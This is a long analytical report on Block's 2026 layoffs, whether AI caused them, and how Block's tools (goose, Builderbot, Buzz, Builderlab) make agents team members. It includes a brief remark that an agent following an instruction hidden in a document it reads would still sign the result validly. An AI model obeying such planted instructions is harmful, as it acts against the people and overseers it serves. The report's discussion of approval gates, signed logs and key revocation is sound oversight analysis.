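Most of the doubling comes from the smaller number of employees. A 40% cut multiplies the ratio by 1/0.6, or 1.67, even if gross profit doesn't grow at all. Growth of 22% multiplies it by 1.22. The two together give

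1.67 × 1.22 ≈ 2.03

| | Gross profit | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.36 billion | 10,000 | $1.04 million |
| The cut without the growth | $10.36 billion | 6,000 | $1.73 million |
| The growth without the cut | $12.63 billion | 10,000 | $1.26 million |
| Both | $12.63 billion | 6,000 | $2.10 million |

Block could therefore be confident in February of coming close to $2 million, since it needed only to make the cut and avoid a serious fall in growth. Avoiding that fall is an achievement that critics of the layoffs might not have expected. But the ratio would have risen just as much if Block had dismissed 4,000 people who had little to do, or if the remaining staff were working much longer hours.

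The year's actual figure will probably be a little lower, because Block had more than 10,000 employees for the first two months. Ten months at 6,000 and two at 10,000 average about 6,700, or $1.9 million per employee. Ahuja said Block has no fixed limit on staff, and she expected it to keep hiring in sales and AI engineering, which would lower the ratio.

A larger problem with using gross profit per employee to measure productivity is that Block lends so much and subtracts loan losses only after calculating gross profit. Income from new loans raises the figure at once, but unpaid loans never lower it. If losses on loans and transactions are subtracted first, the 22% growth in the third quarter falls to about 15%.

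Gross profit per employee leaves out most of the cost of Block's own use of AI for a similar reason. Engineers' pay is an operating expense, and their AI tools presumably are too, so neither affects gross profit. A company could replace an employee with AI services that cost the same and report a higher ratio without saving anything. Adjusted operating income is the better measure here because it should include both wages and AI bills.

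### Whether Block had simply hired too many people

The main rival explanation is that Block had more staff than it needed and used AI as a respectable reason for dismissing them. Dorsey accepted part of this in a post that Estrada quoted, saying Block had "over-hired during COVID", partly by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, and had corrected the mistake in 2024. He argued that blaming the layoffs on overhiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a company that had since moved into lending, banking and buy-now-pay-later.

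Ahuja replied, "I don't think this is about bloat," and pointed to gross profit per employee. It had stayed at around $500,000 while Block grew from a few thousand people to about 13,000, and began to climb only as AI tools spread through the company.

The steady $500,000 in gross profit per employee shows that gross profit kept pace with hiring, but it is weaker evidence that all the hiring was necessary. A company that sells software and payments would normally hope to add fewer staff for its next million customers than for its first million, which would raise its gross profit per employee. Block's did not rise for several years, which could be a sign that the company overhired while it was growing fast.

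The later rise in gross profit per employee doesn't show that AI was the cause either, because Block's workforce was already shrinking. Gross profit grew by 17% in 2025, while gross profit per employee grew by a third according to Ahuja's figures, which implies that the number of employees fell by about an eighth. The rise also coincided with Block's reorganisation by function, which the company was still crediting for its efficiency three months before the layoffs. AI, the reorganisation and the earlier staff reductions all came within the same two years, and any of them could have raised the ratio.

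The two explanations are also compatible. A company with too many people and a useful new technology can cut more deeply than one with only one of them, and Block was probably in that position. The 40% gain per engineer that Ahuja cited in March was too small to explain the cut, and Dorsey had admitted to earlier overhiring. But Block's engineers probably made more code changes in total than before the cut, which would not be expected if the company had only removed idle staff.

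Future results could help to separate the two explanations. Removing surplus staff raises output per person once, after which it should level off, whereas AI tools that keep improving should keep raising it. Code changes per engineer levelled off between April and midyear, which fits the first explanation better, but that is a short period and a crude measure. Gross profit per employee will be a poor guide even over a longer period. If Block meets its 2027 forecast with the same 6,000 people, the figure will rise to about $2.4 million, but more lending could account for most of the increase.

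Nobody can observe how Block would have performed had it kept its 10,000 employees. A firmer answer would require comparing payments companies whose lending grew as fast as Block's, including some that made deep cuts and some that did not, to see whether their profits and reliability diverged afterwards. Block's own past is a poor substitute because its lending, marketing and software reliability were all changing before February.

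Block's experience shows that a large payments company can lose about 40% of its staff and keep growing for at least eight months, which disproves the claim that such a cut must quickly ruin a business. Eight months is too short to rule out slower damage. Shops that have installed Square's equipment and trained their staff on it are unlikely to leave after a few months of worse service, and weaknesses in compliance can take years to reach a court.

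Independent accounts would also help. Nearly all the productivity figures come from Block's executives, who chose what to count and when to start counting. Employees who stayed could say whether AI has taken over their former colleagues' work or they are doing it themselves after hours. Block also has a growing commercial interest in the answer. In August, Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that Dorsey had said other businesses can copy Block's strategy. Block has since begun selling a business version of its internal AI tools, and it expects its first direct revenue from AI products in the last quarter of 2026.

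## Whether companies restructure to justify AI spending

Fortune's headline covers two different kinds of spending. The largest technology companies are building data centres, which counts as capital spending because the buildings and chips last for years. Block and most other companies are customers, and their AI bills are running costs, which reduce profit straight away, as wages do. A company might cut staff because of either kind of spending, but the sums differ so much that each needs its own test.

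### Data centres and AI bills

The more than $730 billion that Rogelberg quoted for 2026 is spending by the companies that build data centres. BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026), an earlier version of the Reuters report that figure came from, put the total at over $700 billion in May and named Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the companies' own forecasts, shown here in billions of dollars.

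| | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies' total spending is nearly three times what it was two years earlier, and that investors are watching for signs of a return. Of the four, only Amazon had a speaker on Ahuja's panel.

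Job cuts could cover only a small part of this spending. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 178,450 job cuts that technology companies announced in the United States between January and November. Not all of them were at these four companies, but if they had been, and each had saved $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, the saving would be about $45 billion a year, or 6% of the $730 billion the companies are spending in 2026. A company pays for a data centre once and saves the wages every year, but even five years of savings would cover less than a third of that $730 billion.

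Companies that build data centres have to earn back the cost mainly from customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and sell AI services, while Meta hopes to sell more advertising. Spending on AI by companies like Block is therefore part of the return the builders are waiting for. Block's job cuts matter to them only if the cuts leave Block more money to spend on AI.

A shortage of cash could still push the builders to cut staff. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, added Oracle to the four and projected that the five companies' capital spending would pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash their businesses bring in for the first time. Technology companies borrowed about $500 billion in the first nine months of the year, after borrowing almost nothing in 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*.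 A smaller payroll frees some cash and may reassure lenders, but it saves far less than the data centres cost.

### Three explanations for a job cut

When a company cuts jobs and mentions AI, the simplest explanation is that AI now does the work. But the company may instead be cutting jobs to pay for AI, even if AI has not yet saved anyone time. Or it may have wanted a smaller staff anyway, because sales were weak or it had hired too many people, and cited AI because that sounded like a better reason. An outsider with full access to the company should find different evidence in each case.

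| | AI does the work | The cut pays for AI | AI is a convenient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cuts fall | On tasks that agents were already doing | Wherever the company can save the most pay | Where it had too many people or wants to do less |
| Output afterwards | Holds up without longer hours | May fall | Holds up if staff had too little to do |
| Costs afterwards | Pay falls by more than AI spending rises | Pay falls and AI spending rises by a similar amount | Pay falls and AI spending hardly changes |
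| Later hiring | Few people for the same tasks | May resume if the AI bill shrinks | Resumes when business improves |

Steady output after a job cut is weak evidence that AI took over the work, because output would also hold up at a company that had dismissed people with little to do. A record from before the cut, showing which tasks agents were completing and how much staff time that freed, would be far more useful. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), the labour-data company Lightcast and Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm behind Blumenfeld's report, similarly think a plan that cites AI must name the work that AI changes.

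At the Wall Street Journal event in March, Ahuja said Block had made its largest cuts in groups close to software development, where agents automate the most, and its smallest in regulated and infrastructure work, Morgan reported. This is some evidence that AI is doing the work of the people Block cut, although Block could also have had too many people in its product teams.

Her account also makes it harder to explain why Block's product development costs fell only modestly. If she is right, it is less likely that most of the people who left worked outside product development. More of the savings may have gone to AI, or to higher pay for the people who stayed.

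Either would fit what Ahuja told the March audience about reinvesting Block's gains. She wanted to spend them on infrastructure, tokens and people who are "truly AI native". In her account, the gains came before the spending, whereas a company that cut staff to cover an AI bill it could no longer afford would have spent first.

### How companies measure the return

By October, the cost of AI had become a problem for at least one company on the panel, Synopsys. Shelagh Glaser said the cost there "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't", and compared employees' use of AI to snacks in the break room. Estrada reported that Synopsys has had to decide who gets premium tools and who uses its internal models. When a provider offered no way to meter use, Synopsys built its own.

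A finance chief can use a meter to see which teams are spending the money, but not whether they are spending it well. Glaser wants to judge how well they spend it by results for customers as well as by product releases.

Heather Zorn said Amazon measures its employees' use of AI first by adoption, then by engagement, and then by efficiency, such as time saved. She ranked revenue growth above all of these, calling it "the ultimate KPI" (key performance indicator). Adoption and engagement measure how much people use AI, which is closer to a cost than to a return. Revenue is what a company ultimately wants, but it also depends on prices, competitors and the economy, so Amazon would need some comparison to know how much of its growth came from AI.

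Saving time is a real benefit, but it doesn't automatically show up in a company's accounts. If 100 employees each save a tenth of their week, the company gains ten people's worth of time but no money. To turn that time into money, it must sell more or pay fewer people. Selling more is slow and depends on customers, whereas a company can cut ten jobs within months.

This is perhaps the most plausible way AI spending could lead to a reorganisation. A finance chief who has to show a return this year can do so fastest by cutting payroll. If AI really did save employees time, the job cuts turn that gain into cash. If managers overestimated the time saved, the company reports the same payroll saving, but the remaining staff work longer hours.

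Block's planned metric, "timed customer value", would come closer to measuring the return on AI spending, but Block would still have to work out how much of that value would have come without AI.

### What a heavy AI user costs

AI bills can drive job cuts only if they are large next to the payroll, as they would be at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some of the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, which would be $5.75 million over a full working year at that rate.

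OpenAI is an extreme case. It runs its own models, so its cost is probably well below the list price. OpenAI also said in a September post in the same series that AI use was growing faster among its researchers than among its other teams. An accountant or salesperson at an ordinary company has far less reason to keep several agents running all day.

Block can't be near that level on average. If each of its 6,000 employees used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, the list-price bill would be $3.6 billion a year, while Block's product development costs about $2.5 billion. But a much lower figure would still matter. If the 4,000 people who left had cost $250,000 each, Block would save $1 billion a year. The remaining 6,000 could use all of that up by spending

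$1 billion / (6,000 × 250) ≈ $670

each per working day on AI, a little over a quarter of the OpenAI median. Block's actual AI bill would show how close it is to that point.

The price of AI is also falling extremely fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. Their research group, Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach a set score on each of five standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In an example that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats, a model scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model achieved about the same score for 0.04 cents. The full report, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of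 thought*, gives the average fall as 47% a quarter, which compounds over a year to

1 / (1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 13

At that rate, AI work that costs $600,000 this year would cost about $46,000 next year and $3,600 the year after.

Few companies will see their bills fall like that. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the average price customers pay. Employees give agents longer tasks and move to better models as they come out. If a company's use of AI, measured at a constant level of performance, grows 13-fold in a year, its bill stays the same. Glaser's experience at Synopsys suggests that use can grow faster than prices fall. Tests in mathematics and chess may also be a poor guide to the cost of handling invoices.

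The falling price of AI weakens the argument that companies need permanent job cuts to pay for it. If managers expected next year's bill to be a thirteenth of this year's, they could wait. Cutting staff to cover the bill makes sense only if they plan to keep buying more and better AI, as Ahuja described in March.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most quoted figures for the whole economy come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers announce and groups them by cause, relying on the employers' own explanations. Some of the announced cuts may happen years later or not at all.

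Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October. They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Market and economic conditions remained the most common reason, at 33%. The next table compares the first eleven months of each year. The AI figure for 2025 is calculated from the 160% increase that CFi.CN gives.

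| Announced job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI | about 54,800 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | about 1,116,000 | 550,117 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

AI's share of planned job cuts has more than quadrupled, but much of the increase comes from a fall in other cuts. Government job cuts alone dropped by 92%, from roughly 300,000 to 23,794. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would now be about 12%. Employers have blamed AI this year for the planned loss of fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States. Block's 4,000 or so cuts account for nearly 3% of the planned losses blamed on AI.

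The monthly figures vary too much to be a good measure of what AI can do. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's. October's total can't have been much above 1,300, or 3% of that month's cuts. Silvio Tavares, chief executive of the credit-scoring company VantageScore, had predicted at the March event that layoffs from AI would accelerate dramatically over the next year. They may still do so, but so far they have not risen steadily.

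One company may account for most of November's jump. Procter & Gamble announced plans that month to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where it is based, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, and consumer products companies announced 16,807. If Challenger counted the plan under AI, November's AI total includes job losses that will be spread over several years. Factory machinery may also replace more of those workers than AI agents do.

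Even so, consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too and tying it to long-term plans, according to remarks by Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Insurers process claims and forms, which agents can plausibly handle, and they don't have data centre bills on the scale of Google's.

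### Surveys, payrolls and productivity

A count of layoffs misses the jobs that companies never fill. If a bank used to hire 50 graduates a year and now hires 20 because agents do the routine work, it has announced no cuts. Researchers can look for such losses in payroll records by comparing employment in occupations where AI could do much of the work with employment in those where it could do little. This method doesn't depend on what employers say about their motives, but something else, such as higher interest rates, may have reduced employment in the occupations where AI could do more at the same time.

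Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the evidence on AI use, jobs and productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They concluded that the effects on jobs so far appear small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. AI use is growing rapidly, but most firms don't use it very intensively or at all. A firm that hardly uses AI can't be using it to do the work of the people it dismissed.

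Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The researchers also expect most of the change in the labour market to come later. Large companies may already be seeing more of it. CFi.CN reports that large companies adopting AI have laid off a relatively high proportion of staff. But these companies also had room to overhire and have the biggest AI bills, so that finding fits all three explanations.

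If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the United States should be producing more per hour of work. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, believes a small gain in productivity has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it.

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a more pessimistic figure. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco grew by only 0.07%. That measure compares output with both labour and equipment, and removes the effect of working them harder. Part of the gap is to be expected, because workers with more equipment produce more per hour even when the technology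 is no better.

These figures make it unlikely that AI had replaced a large share of American workers by early 2026, but they are much too coarse to show whether employers are telling the truth about particular cuts. Employers say they are cutting 142,393 jobs because of AI. If AI took over all of that work with no loss of output, the country would produce the same amount with about 0.09% fewer workers. Productivity would rise by about 0.09%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the statistics.

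### Whether companies blame AI for ordinary cuts

Employers have reasons to prefer AI as an explanation. Blaming weak sales or overhiring means admitting to a problem or a mistake, while blaming AI makes a company sound modern. Investors may reward that explanation, though perhaps not for long. According to Morgan's figures, Block's shares rose after its announcement but had lost nearly all of that gain by 27 March, a month after the announcement.

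Companies have also had many ordinary reasons to restructure. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Challenger's figures for technology companies are weak evidence that some employers now blame AI for job cuts they would once have attributed to restructuring or a weak market. Across all industries, cuts attributed to AI rose by nearly 88,000 between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while technology companies' total cuts rose by only about 25,000. Until November, technology companies had made most of the AI-related cuts. If even half of the 88,000 were theirs, their cuts for other reasons would have fallen by about 19,000. That fall may also mean that their other problems eased.

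Blaming AI for job cuts, however, frightens the remaining employees and can anger customers and politicians. An employer that only wanted an excuse could attract less attention by citing market conditions, as many still do.

AI agents can also now do a lot of skilled work. Udinmwen reported that at OpenAI they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail at 75% of the harder coding tasks involved in running models for users. Because their abilities are so uneven, agents won't replace many whole jobs, but they can let eight people do the work of a team of ten.

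Critics who look for proof that AI had already taken over the work may also misjudge employers who cut jobs because they expect it to, as Block partly seems to have done. Such cuts look like an excuse because AI is not yet doing the work, even if managers sincerely believe it will. If the managers are wrong, the company will have to hire again or do less.

Employers are probably attributing some ordinary cuts to AI, but we can't tell how many from the available figures. There is weaker support for Fortune's suggestion that companies generally restructure to justify their AI spending. Savings on staff are too small to justify the spending on data centres. The suggestion is more plausible for companies that buy AI, where heavy use can cost as much as an employee and cutting jobs is the quickest way to show a return. To test it, researchers would need the AI bills and payrolls of many such companies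 before and after their cuts. Fortune would be right if the companies whose bills grew fastest also cut the most staff, including in departments where agents do very little.

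## How Block's software makes an agent a member of a team

Ahuja's forecast that companies will list agents on their org charts does not specify what an agent's entry would represent. An employee's entry represents someone whom colleagues can find, instruct and hold to account, but an agent's might represent only some written instructions and a model rented from another company. Block has built four tools that make an agent more than that. The first, goose, gave each engineer a private helper. In 2026 Block added Builderbot, Buzz and Builderlab, which brought agents into shared conversations and gave them identities of their own.

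### goose and Builderbot

A language model produces only text, so an agent needs other software to turn that text into action. At Block, goose does this. If the model's output is a request to open a file, goose opens it and passes the contents back to the model, which then generates the next step. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or a person stops it. Agents like goose can reach other programs and data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Block developed with the AI company Anthropic.

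At first, Block's staff each worked with an agent alone. In *Buzz!*, a post on Block's engineering blog, one engineer recalls people copying an agent's output into the chat program Slack and pasting their colleagues' replies back to the agent. The engineer concludes that agents made "individual work faster and teamwork slower". Block's favourite statistic, code changes per engineer, would not directly show the slower teamwork.

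Most coding tools work within a single repository, the store of code for one project, but Block has hundreds of millions of lines of code spread over hundreds of services. Block (2026) announced Builderbot in June to get around this limit. Builderbot runs on goose and coordinates several agents across all of Block's code. Staff use it through Slack, where colleagues can watch it work. It was in use by April at the latest, when the venture capital firm a16z mentioned it in *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026).

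### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an engineer on Cash App notices that some refunds show the wrong date, and the fault lies in a Square service that the engineer has never worked on. With Builderbot, the repair would go roughly like this:

1. The engineer tags Builderbot in a Slack thread and describes the fault in a sentence or two. Builderbot can also take the job from Linear or Jira, where teams keep lists of work to be done.
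2. Builderbot searches Block's code for the part that produces the date and examines how that service works.
3. It plans the change in the thread. Colleagues can redirect it, perhaps by pointing out that an accounting report uses the same date.
4. It creates a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes can't affect customers, and writes the change there.
5. It opens a pull request, which is a formal proposal to add the change to the main code. Automated tests run, and Builderbot corrects its work if any of them fail.
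6. A reviewer comments on the change and Builderbot revises it.
7. A person approves the change, which then merges into the main code.

People therefore decide at the beginning, when someone asks for the change, and at the end, when someone decides whether to approve it. They can also steer the work in between, but don't have to. Ahuja described the final approval in October, whereas Block wrote in June only that people "step in where humans add the most value".

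The Cash App engineer knows what date customers should see, but someone on the Square team is more likely to notice that the repair breaks something else. Block's announcement does not specify which of them must approve the repair. It does limit Builderbot to source code and system settings, with no access to customer data. A mistake in step 2 therefore can't expose anyone's payments, although faulty code could still mishandle them after step 7.

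Block put Builderbot's volume at more than 200,000 operations a day and about 1,500 merged pull requests a week, or roughly 15% of all changes to production code. The total would then be about 10,000 changes a week. Over seven days, the operations come to about 1.4 million, or

1,400,000 / 1,500 ≈ 930

for each merged change. Block doesn't define an operation. It is presumably something small, such as one search or one test, and the total probably includes work that people rejected. Block's reliability engineers also use Builderbot when systems fail, according to the podcast IT Ops Query, and some of the operations may come from that.

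Merged changes are a better measure, but they vary in size. Block's head of AI capabilities, Brad Axen, credits Builderbot with "the scaffolding and the repetitive work" on a set of new Square features. If that is typical, 15% of the changes could represent well under 15% of the engineering work. The share may also have stopped growing, since Ahuja gave the same 15% in October, though she may have been quoting the June figure.

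The human decision at the end also takes time. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 1,500 changes a week, they need 250 hours, which is full-time work for about six people. At half an hour each, the work takes 750 hours, or about 19 people. Block can easily afford either, but reviewers with dozens of changes waiting will be tempted to skim.

Hyrax (2026), a software firm, criticised the information these reviewers receive. It wants every pull request from Builderbot to include the original request, any later steering and the agent's plan, and the automated checks to block a merge if any of these is missing. Without them, a reviewer can see what changed but has to guess why.

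Hyrax also raises the problem of two people steering the same job. In a hypothetical example, one engineer asks Builderbot to rework how customers log in, and another tells it partway through to use a different method of keeping them logged in. If Builderbot tries to satisfy both, the code may pass every test and still make no sense as a whole. This is a smaller version of the dispute between two DRIs. An employee given conflicting instructions would normally ask a manager which to follow, but a Slack thread has no one in that role unless the team appoints someone.

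### An agent with its own key

In July 2026, Block released Buzz, a workspace with channels, calls, code storage and automated workflows. Dorsey wrote in his launch post, quoted in noze's *Buzz*, that it was meant to make Block less dependent on Slack and on GitHub, where many programmers store and discuss their code. Constantin (2026) noted in *Jack Dorsey's Block takes on Slack with Buzz* that users of other team chat tools would find it familiar. Its main novelty is the status it gives agents.

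In most chat tools, PYMNTS explained, an agent uses a person's account. This causes problems when a team shares the agent. An agent using an engineer's account can open everything the engineer can, and if it deletes a file, the record shows that the engineer deleted it. Block had this problem with its first agent in Slack. When it polled staff on whose credentials a shared agent should use, everyone suggested someone else's, according to Block's engineer.

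Buzz instead gives each agent a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its actions with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. The agent's owner uses a separate key to sign an authorisation that sets narrow terms for what the agent may do.

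From then on, the agent signs its own messages and code changes, and Buzz stores them in the same log as everyone else's. If an agent repaired the refund date, a manager could use the log to see which agent wrote the repair, who had authorised that agent and on what conditions. The engineering post describes this as a deliberate choice, saying that "authorization does not erase authorship."

A signature can't show that the work is good or that the owner knew about it. It also gives little protection against someone who hides a harmful instruction in a document the agent reads, because an agent that follows the instruction will still sign the result with a valid key.

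The channels people add an agent to partly determine what it can read. Block's *Buzz*, the guide published with the code, compares choosing these channels to deciding what a human teammate should see. Teams can also connect databases, customer records and files under permissions they set, according to Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026). Inside a channel, agents can do most of what people can, including starting new channels and bringing in other members. An agent with limited access to data may therefore still have a lot of freedom to organise work.

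The owner's role continues after the agent starts work. If someone steals the agent's key, the company can cancel it without replacing the owner's identity, and can end any session in progress. Once the company removes the owner from Buzz, the agent cannot reconnect. This should prevent agents from running for years after the people who set them up have left. But if the finance manager who owns the invoicing agent resigns, the company presumably has to find that agent a new owner or do without it.

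An agent in Buzz can come from outside the company. Nous Research's *Buzz Integration* explains how to connect Hermes, an agent from another developer. Hermes can run on an employee's desktop or on a server, and Buzz checks its signature either way. Colleagues can therefore tell from an agent's membership that someone in the workspace let it in, but they learn little about who made it or whose model it uses.

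SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that when Buzz launched, Block had not finished its approval gates, which pause an automated process until someone approves the next step. Block's guide also lists them as work in progress. The gates would let a company enforce the final human decision that Ahuja described. Without them, people can still review an agent's work, but the company relies more on each team to make sure this happens. Approval can also be very informal. In one of the guide's examples, an agent drafts the notes for a new software release, and the release goes out after someone reacts with a thumbs-up.

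The shared log deals with part of Hyrax's complaint. Block's engineer describes giving each new feature or bug a temporary channel that keeps the discussion, code, test results and merge decision together. A reviewer could look up the original request and see where two colleagues had given the agent conflicting instructions, but somebody would still have to notice the conflict before merging the code.

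### What a chart entry needs

None of these tools requires an org chart. Builderbot responds when tagged in Slack whether or not it appears on a chart, and Buzz has its own record of members. Adding an agent to a chart takes much less than giving it what it needs to do its work.

| Behind the box | How Block's tools provide it | Does a chart entry need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | The agent's own key in Buzz | Yes, so that people know which agent the box refers to |
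| Responsible person | The owner who signs the authorisation | Yes, so that the box connects to someone who can answer for it |
| Job | Instructions written by people | Yes, at least in a few words |
| Access | Channel membership and permissions | No, although Cheek's proposed chart would show it |
| Record of actions | The signed log | No |
| Context and memory | Channel history and stored memory | No |

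A company could keep the first three items in a spreadsheet. Many companies have long done something similar with service accounts, which are separate logins for automated programs such as overnight backups. A service account may have a name, limited permissions and a responsible employee. Buzz offers stronger proof of who did what and lets agents take part in conversations, but giving software its own login doesn't make it part of the staff.

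A chart could still help people outside the team. Someone in the legal department who gets an odd message from an invoicing agent needs to know what the agent is for and whom to call about it. A chart that lists only people may also mislead readers about a team's capacity. In an interview with a16z, Block's business lead, Owen Jennings, discussed teams of three doing what teams of 14 used to do. A chart listing only the three people would omit much of what produces such a team's output.

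Listing every agent would be impractical, however. Block's engineer often has one advanced agent direct many cheaper, faster ones, which research, build and test at the same time. The agents bring in other agents and divide the work into side channels, sometimes in ways nobody planned. A helper agent might be needed for only an afternoon, so its box on the chart would be out of date before most employees saw it. A company would do better to list the lead agent, or any agent that keeps the same job for months.

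It is also hard to say where an agent should sit on an org chart, and Ahuja left the question open. An agent in Buzz has an owner, belongs to channels that whole teams use, and can direct other agents. A conventional chart has one line from each box to its supervisor, so it can show only some of these relationships.

Buzz also holds some of the information that Cheek wants on a chart, including who authorised an agent and which channels it can enter. It keeps records of what agents have spent, but it encrypts them so that the server can't read them, and the records don't set spending limits. A company that wanted Cheek's chart would have to collect the costs from the agents' owners and add the limits itself.

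### What "developing" an agent involves

People usually give agents the context and changing goals that Ahuja mentioned by changing the material and tools around the model. Work at Block doesn't normally alter the model itself, which may come from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and serve thousands of other customers.

An employee picks up a lot from meetings and from watching colleagues, but an agent has only the context people give it or let it search, which is mostly text. It can't use a decision made over lunch until somebody writes it down. This is a good reason to keep discussions next to the work, as Buzz does, because an agent can then search months of decisions without waiting for someone to explain them. Buzz can also store an agent's memory between tasks.

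Dhanji Prasanna, Block's technology chief, explained in Sequoia Capital's *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna* that when someone tries a workflow with goose and likes it, they can save it as a "recipe" and share it with teammates. Prasanna called this letting goose learn by doing, though Block saves the workflow as a script. A colleague can run it the same day, whereas a new employee might need weeks to learn the same procedure, but a bad recipe spreads just as quickly as a good one.

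Changes in goals are harder to pass on. Suppose Block decides to make fewer small loans. An employee who hears this in a meeting will probably realise that next week's marketing email needs to change too. An agent might too, if it has the new policy and information linking it to the email. But the old lending target may still be in the agent's instructions or in a channel it searches. Buzz's long record helps only if people mark which decisions no longer apply, so someone has to maintain both the record and the agent.

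A company can widen an agent's access gradually, much as a manager comes to trust a new employee. An agent might start by drafting refunds for a person to send, then send small ones itself, then larger ones. A person who has handled a hundred small refunds well will usually know to be careful with a very large one. But an agent can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar, so its record is a less reliable guide, and each increase in access needs its own test.

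Testing is the part of developing an agent that least resembles training a person. A team can give an agent the same hundred past refund cases before and after changing its instructions and compare the results, whereas a person would remember the cases. The team should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model behind the agent. Buzz lets a project keep its identity, permissions and history through such a change, so an agent could keep its name and place on the chart but make different mistakes. Neither Block's announcement of Builderbot nor its engineering post on Buzz describes how the company tests for this.

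So "developing" an agent is closer to maintaining software than to bringing on a junior colleague, although it needs some of a manager's knowledge. The best person to do it may be someone in finance who knows why an invoice looks wrong, even if they can't code. This fits Ahuja's expectation that ordinary workers will train and deploy agents.

### Builderlab and Block's interest in the prediction

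In November 2026, about a month after Ahuja's panel, Block launched Builderlab, which builds on Buzz and offers Block's internal tools to other businesses. Faye (2026) described the agents as "named, auditable members of the team" in *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*. In Buzz, they have names, avatars and personalities.

Block can trace an agent's work through its keys, so it could trace the work of an agent called "refunds-2" just as accurately as that of one with a friendly name and avatar. A memorable name makes an agent easier to find and tag in a busy channel. It also makes the agent seem more like a colleague, which suits a company selling a workspace for people and agents together.

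Block plans to give the software away and charge customers for running it for them. Paul Gillin, a SiliconANGLE editor who co-hosted the site's coverage of the launch, noted that Block said little about its commercial plans. Faye's article comes from that coverage and carries a disclosure notice, so it is not the most detached source, which makes Gillin's remark more significant. According to 商傳媒, Dorsey told the audience that Block had built the tools for its own use and opened them to others because it saw a business opportunity far larger than Block.

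Ahuja therefore had a commercial interest in the future she predicted. A company that treats agents as members of its organisation is a likely customer for Builderlab, and Block expected its first direct revenue from AI products in the quarter that began 12 days before she spoke. As finance chief, she presumably knew this. Her forecast closely resembles Block's sales pitch for Buzz, in which Axen said every company would need a place for people and agents to work together.

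Block may not earn much from its AI products for now. They would have to bring in about $32 million a quarter after direct costs to add even 1% to the company's quarterly gross profit of $3.24 billion. Companies can also run Buzz on their own servers without paying Block. In the short term, Block may gain more from persuading investors that it has become an AI company than from selling hosting.

Ahuja could still be right despite the commercial interest. Block used agents heavily before it tried to sell them, and its engineers complained about copied messages and borrowed credentials, which are real problems that other companies are likely to meet. These problems are good reasons to give agents their own identities and owners, but weaker reasons to put them on an org chart, since Buzz solves both without one. Block had published no figures on Buzz's use outside the company when it came out,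 according to SiliconANGLE, so there was little sign yet of how many other employers wanted agents as members.

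## How many companies already list AI agents

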